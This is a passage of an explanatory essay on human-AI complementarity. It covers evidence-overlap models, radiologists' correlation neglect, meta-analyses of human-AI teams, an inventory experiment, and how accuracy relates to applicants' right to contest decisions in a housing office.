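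In their model, someone has to estimate a number, such as an applicant's income, and the loss is the average squared error. The *precision* of evidence is one divided by its variance, so more precise evidence lies closer to the truth. Let *k* be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, *h* that of the person's evidence and *m* that of the AI's. Let *s* be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The losses are

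person alone: 1 / (*k* + *h*)

AI alone: 1 / (*k* + *m*)

together: 1 / *T* + 2*sm* / *T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *m*.

The term 2*sm* / *T*² is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears if the two share no evidence. Comparing the three losses gives the condition for complementarity. The pair beats the person if

*m* > (2*s* − 1)(*k* + *h*),

and it beats the AI if

2*sm*(*k* + *m*) < *h*(*k* + *h* + *m*).

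Suppose *k* and *h* are both 1, and the person already has 60 per cent of the AI's evidence. The pair then beats the person only if *m* is above 0.4, and beats the AI only if *m* is below about 1.21. The table shows the losses for three models; lower losses are better.

| | Weak model (*m* = 0.2) | Equal model (*m* = 1) | Strong model (*m* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
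| Model alone | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Together, with shared evidence counted twice | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| Together, with shared evidence counted once | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.397 |

The weak model makes the person slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what he already knows and he takes the repetition for confirmation. The equal model helps. The strong model does better without him, because his double counting does more harm than his own evidence does good. The pair does better when their evidence overlaps less. If the person has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak model helps him. In this example, once he has more than three quarters of the AI's evidence, the pair can't beat both the person alone and the AI alone at any level of *m*.

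A person who counted shared evidence only once would always do at least as well as the better of the two. Amin and colleagues suggest training and better interfaces to bring people closer to this. The housing office could start by listing, next to each recommendation, the documents the model was given.

Even a perfect reasoner can be unsure whether using an AI's prediction will improve his judgment if he doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows only that the AI's predictions are related to the truth to at least some minimum degree. If its errors are unrelated to his, or tend to go the opposite way, he can give its prediction a small weight and be sure of improving on his own judgment. If its errors tend to go the same way as his, he can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or he is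 bad enough, to make up for it.

Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction in forecasting and social science. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it. Their guarantee also covers only augmentation, because they compare the pair with the person alone.

### Radiologists with a better AI system

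Correlation neglect also appears among professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities for possible conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged each reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

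The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They did become more accurate on average when they saw the clinical history, which means they could use information that the AI lacked.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Treating the prediction as independent can make it harmful, whereas underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful.

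Because of these mistakes, the best policy was to assign most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. A radiologist with AI assistance was the best choice for few patients, but would be for many more if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The 78 per cent figure is for a research system from 2019, not for current products.

Like the deferral designs described earlier, this approach lets an office achieve complementarity across its whole caseload without making a joint decision on any single file.

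### What hundreds of experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that did not generate text or images. The re-analysis of human learning drew its studies from this paper. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI. It uses AI agents to find and read new experiments, extract the results and update the averages. The October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers.

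The table again uses Hedges' *g*, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results used in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures would put a person working with AI about five points above people working alone, and three and a half points below the better of the person and the AI. AI therefore usually helps people, but on average an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use whichever was stronger alone. The shortfall against the stronger one looks larger in the 2026 figures, but it may not have grown, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

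Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, come with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not that people improved on what the AI could do alone. Comparing the pair with the better of the person or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores. When the two scores are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck.

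Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2026 analysis, about 93 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, as estimated by the statistic *I*². The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular office.

In the 2024 analysis, much depended on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

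| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The clinicians' results fit this explanation.

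How people and AI share the work may also affect their joint results. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave each side its own part of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better joint results, but they may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

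Both analyses require a score for the person alone, so they exclude tasks that a person can do only with AI. They include only peer-reviewed studies, and they pool accuracy with other measures of performance, such as speed in the 2026 analysis. AI agents extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Neither analysis measures how organisations treated the people affected by a decision.

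### A case where the pair won

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, report a clear success. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed a product's stock, deciding how much to order in each of many periods. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Each participant played three games, one under each arrangement that involved a person. The scores show profit on a common scale.

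| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A language model that saw the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| A person who saw the language model's suggestion and reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's suggestion did about 10 per cent better than the language model alone or a person without it, whichever did better. The person without the language model still had the formula's suggestion, so was not entirely unaided.

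Participants helped by noticing what the language model had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model did not always detect this, and participants ordered more than it suggested. When they sold blazers, they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached.

In this task, participants improved the results when they could change every order the system recommended, but not when the system made the decisions and they could only give it guidance every four periods. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model, or a better way of turning guidance into orders, could reverse this result.

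People working with a model can also outperform both the model and unaided people on average, even if no individual beats both the model and their own unaided score. Suppose one caseworker alone gets 70 per cent of files right, another gets 90, and the model gets 80. If the weaker caseworker copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, their average rises from 80 to 85 per cent, which is also above the model's score. But the weaker caseworker has only matched the model, and the stronger one has not improved.

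Baek and colleagues estimated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants, depending on the game, beat both. The average gain for individuals was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that participants working with AI did better than they did alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. This is another sign that people do more than copy the AI's answers. However, the models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the finding again compares the pair with the person alone.

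### As models improve

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually beats the pair. In their theory, this happens only because people misuse the AI's output. But even perfect use may soon add very little. The strong model in the example already has 90 per cent of the person's evidence, and a person who perfectly combined the model's output with their own evidence would reduce the model's loss only from 0.400 to 0.397.

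Careful checking also becomes harder to sustain as models improve. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that it costs more to motivate people to inspect a better model, because they expect to find nothing. Suppose a caseworker spends ten minutes checking each file and catches every mistake. He finds a mistake about every 100 minutes if the model is wrong on one file in ten, but only about every 17 hours if it is wrong on one in 100.

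However, better reasoning does not give a model facts that nobody has entered, so a caseworker who knows about the warehouse worker's lost hours still has an advantage. He may soon lose it if the office asks every applicant to upload recent wage slips, because the model can then use them too. The radiologists' advantage was similar, since the AI lacked the clinical histories largely because privacy rules and practical obstacles made them hard to collect for training.

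Developers could also build models to provide information that people lack. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers in the radiology study, points out in the same Wharton discussion that a slightly weaker model trained on such information may lead to better joint decisions than the most accurate model. Byun and Wilder likewise want developers to train and test language models for the new information the models add. A city that bought such a model would still have to compare the joint decisions with those of the strongest model working alone.

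### Being right and being heard

A person and an AI model can achieve complementarity and still perform poorly. If a caseworker decides 60 per cent of applications correctly, the model 62 per cent and the two together 65 per cent, the pair does better than either alone but still gets 35 per cent wrong. Ferrario and colleagues add that a good overall result can hide worse errors for some groups, and that accountability and compliance with the law also matter.

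Hybrid intelligence is meant to produce better results. Contestation can also improve results, but it protects the applicant's right to be heard too, meaning that someone with the power to change the decision considers her reasons and answers them. An office can improve its results without protecting this right, and vice versa.

In an invented office, the caseworkers alone get 80 per cent of applications right, the model alone gets 85 per cent, and together they get 92 per cent. Refusal letters give no reasons, and nobody answers objections. The office passes the test of results, but the warehouse worker may be among the 8 per cent of applicants whose cases it gets wrong, and she has no way to tell anyone that her employer halved her hours.

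In another office, the caseworkers and the model are just as accurate alone but get only 83 per cent right together. Every refused applicant receives reasons and can put her case to an official with the authority to change the decision. The official reads the warehouse worker's wage slips, explains that the benefit rules count only last year's income, considers whether an exception applies, and refuses her again. She has had a proper hearing, but the office overall still makes more mistakes than the model would alone.

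High accuracy does not remove the need for a hearing. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only on cases with known answers, so the measure cannot show whether a new decision is right. If an applicant contests a refusal with her wage slips, an official who replies that the office is right 92 per cent of the time has not answered her argument. Accuracy still matters where hearings are available, because many people whom an office wrongly refuses never object.

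There is still a good case for combining the caseworker and the model. Of the 1,000 applications divided up earlier, both were wrong on 30. No rule for choosing between their answers can correct those errors, but new information can, and the applicant often has it. Her objection can therefore reveal mistakes that the caseworker and the model share.

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, build contestation into a hybrid system. The person and the AI both watch for results that conflict with agreed values, such as fairness, and either can start a contestation when they notice one. They explain their views to each other and discuss what to change, and the person has the final say. The system records the reasons, and the person and the AI then monitor the effects of the change.

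Jonker and colleagues proposed this design and illustrated it with an example about fair negotiation, but they did not test whether it improves decisions. In their design, the challenge comes from inside the system, but for the housing office, the applicant or her adviser would also have to be able to start the process.

The office should measure the two aims separately, by comparing joint accuracy with that of the reviewer or the model alone, whichever is more accurate, and by checking whether each objection received a reasoned answer. The office has power over whether the applicant can pay her rent, so it owes her a hearing and an answer when she disputes how it used that power. If it valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, it could abolish them once the model became so accurate that reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected.
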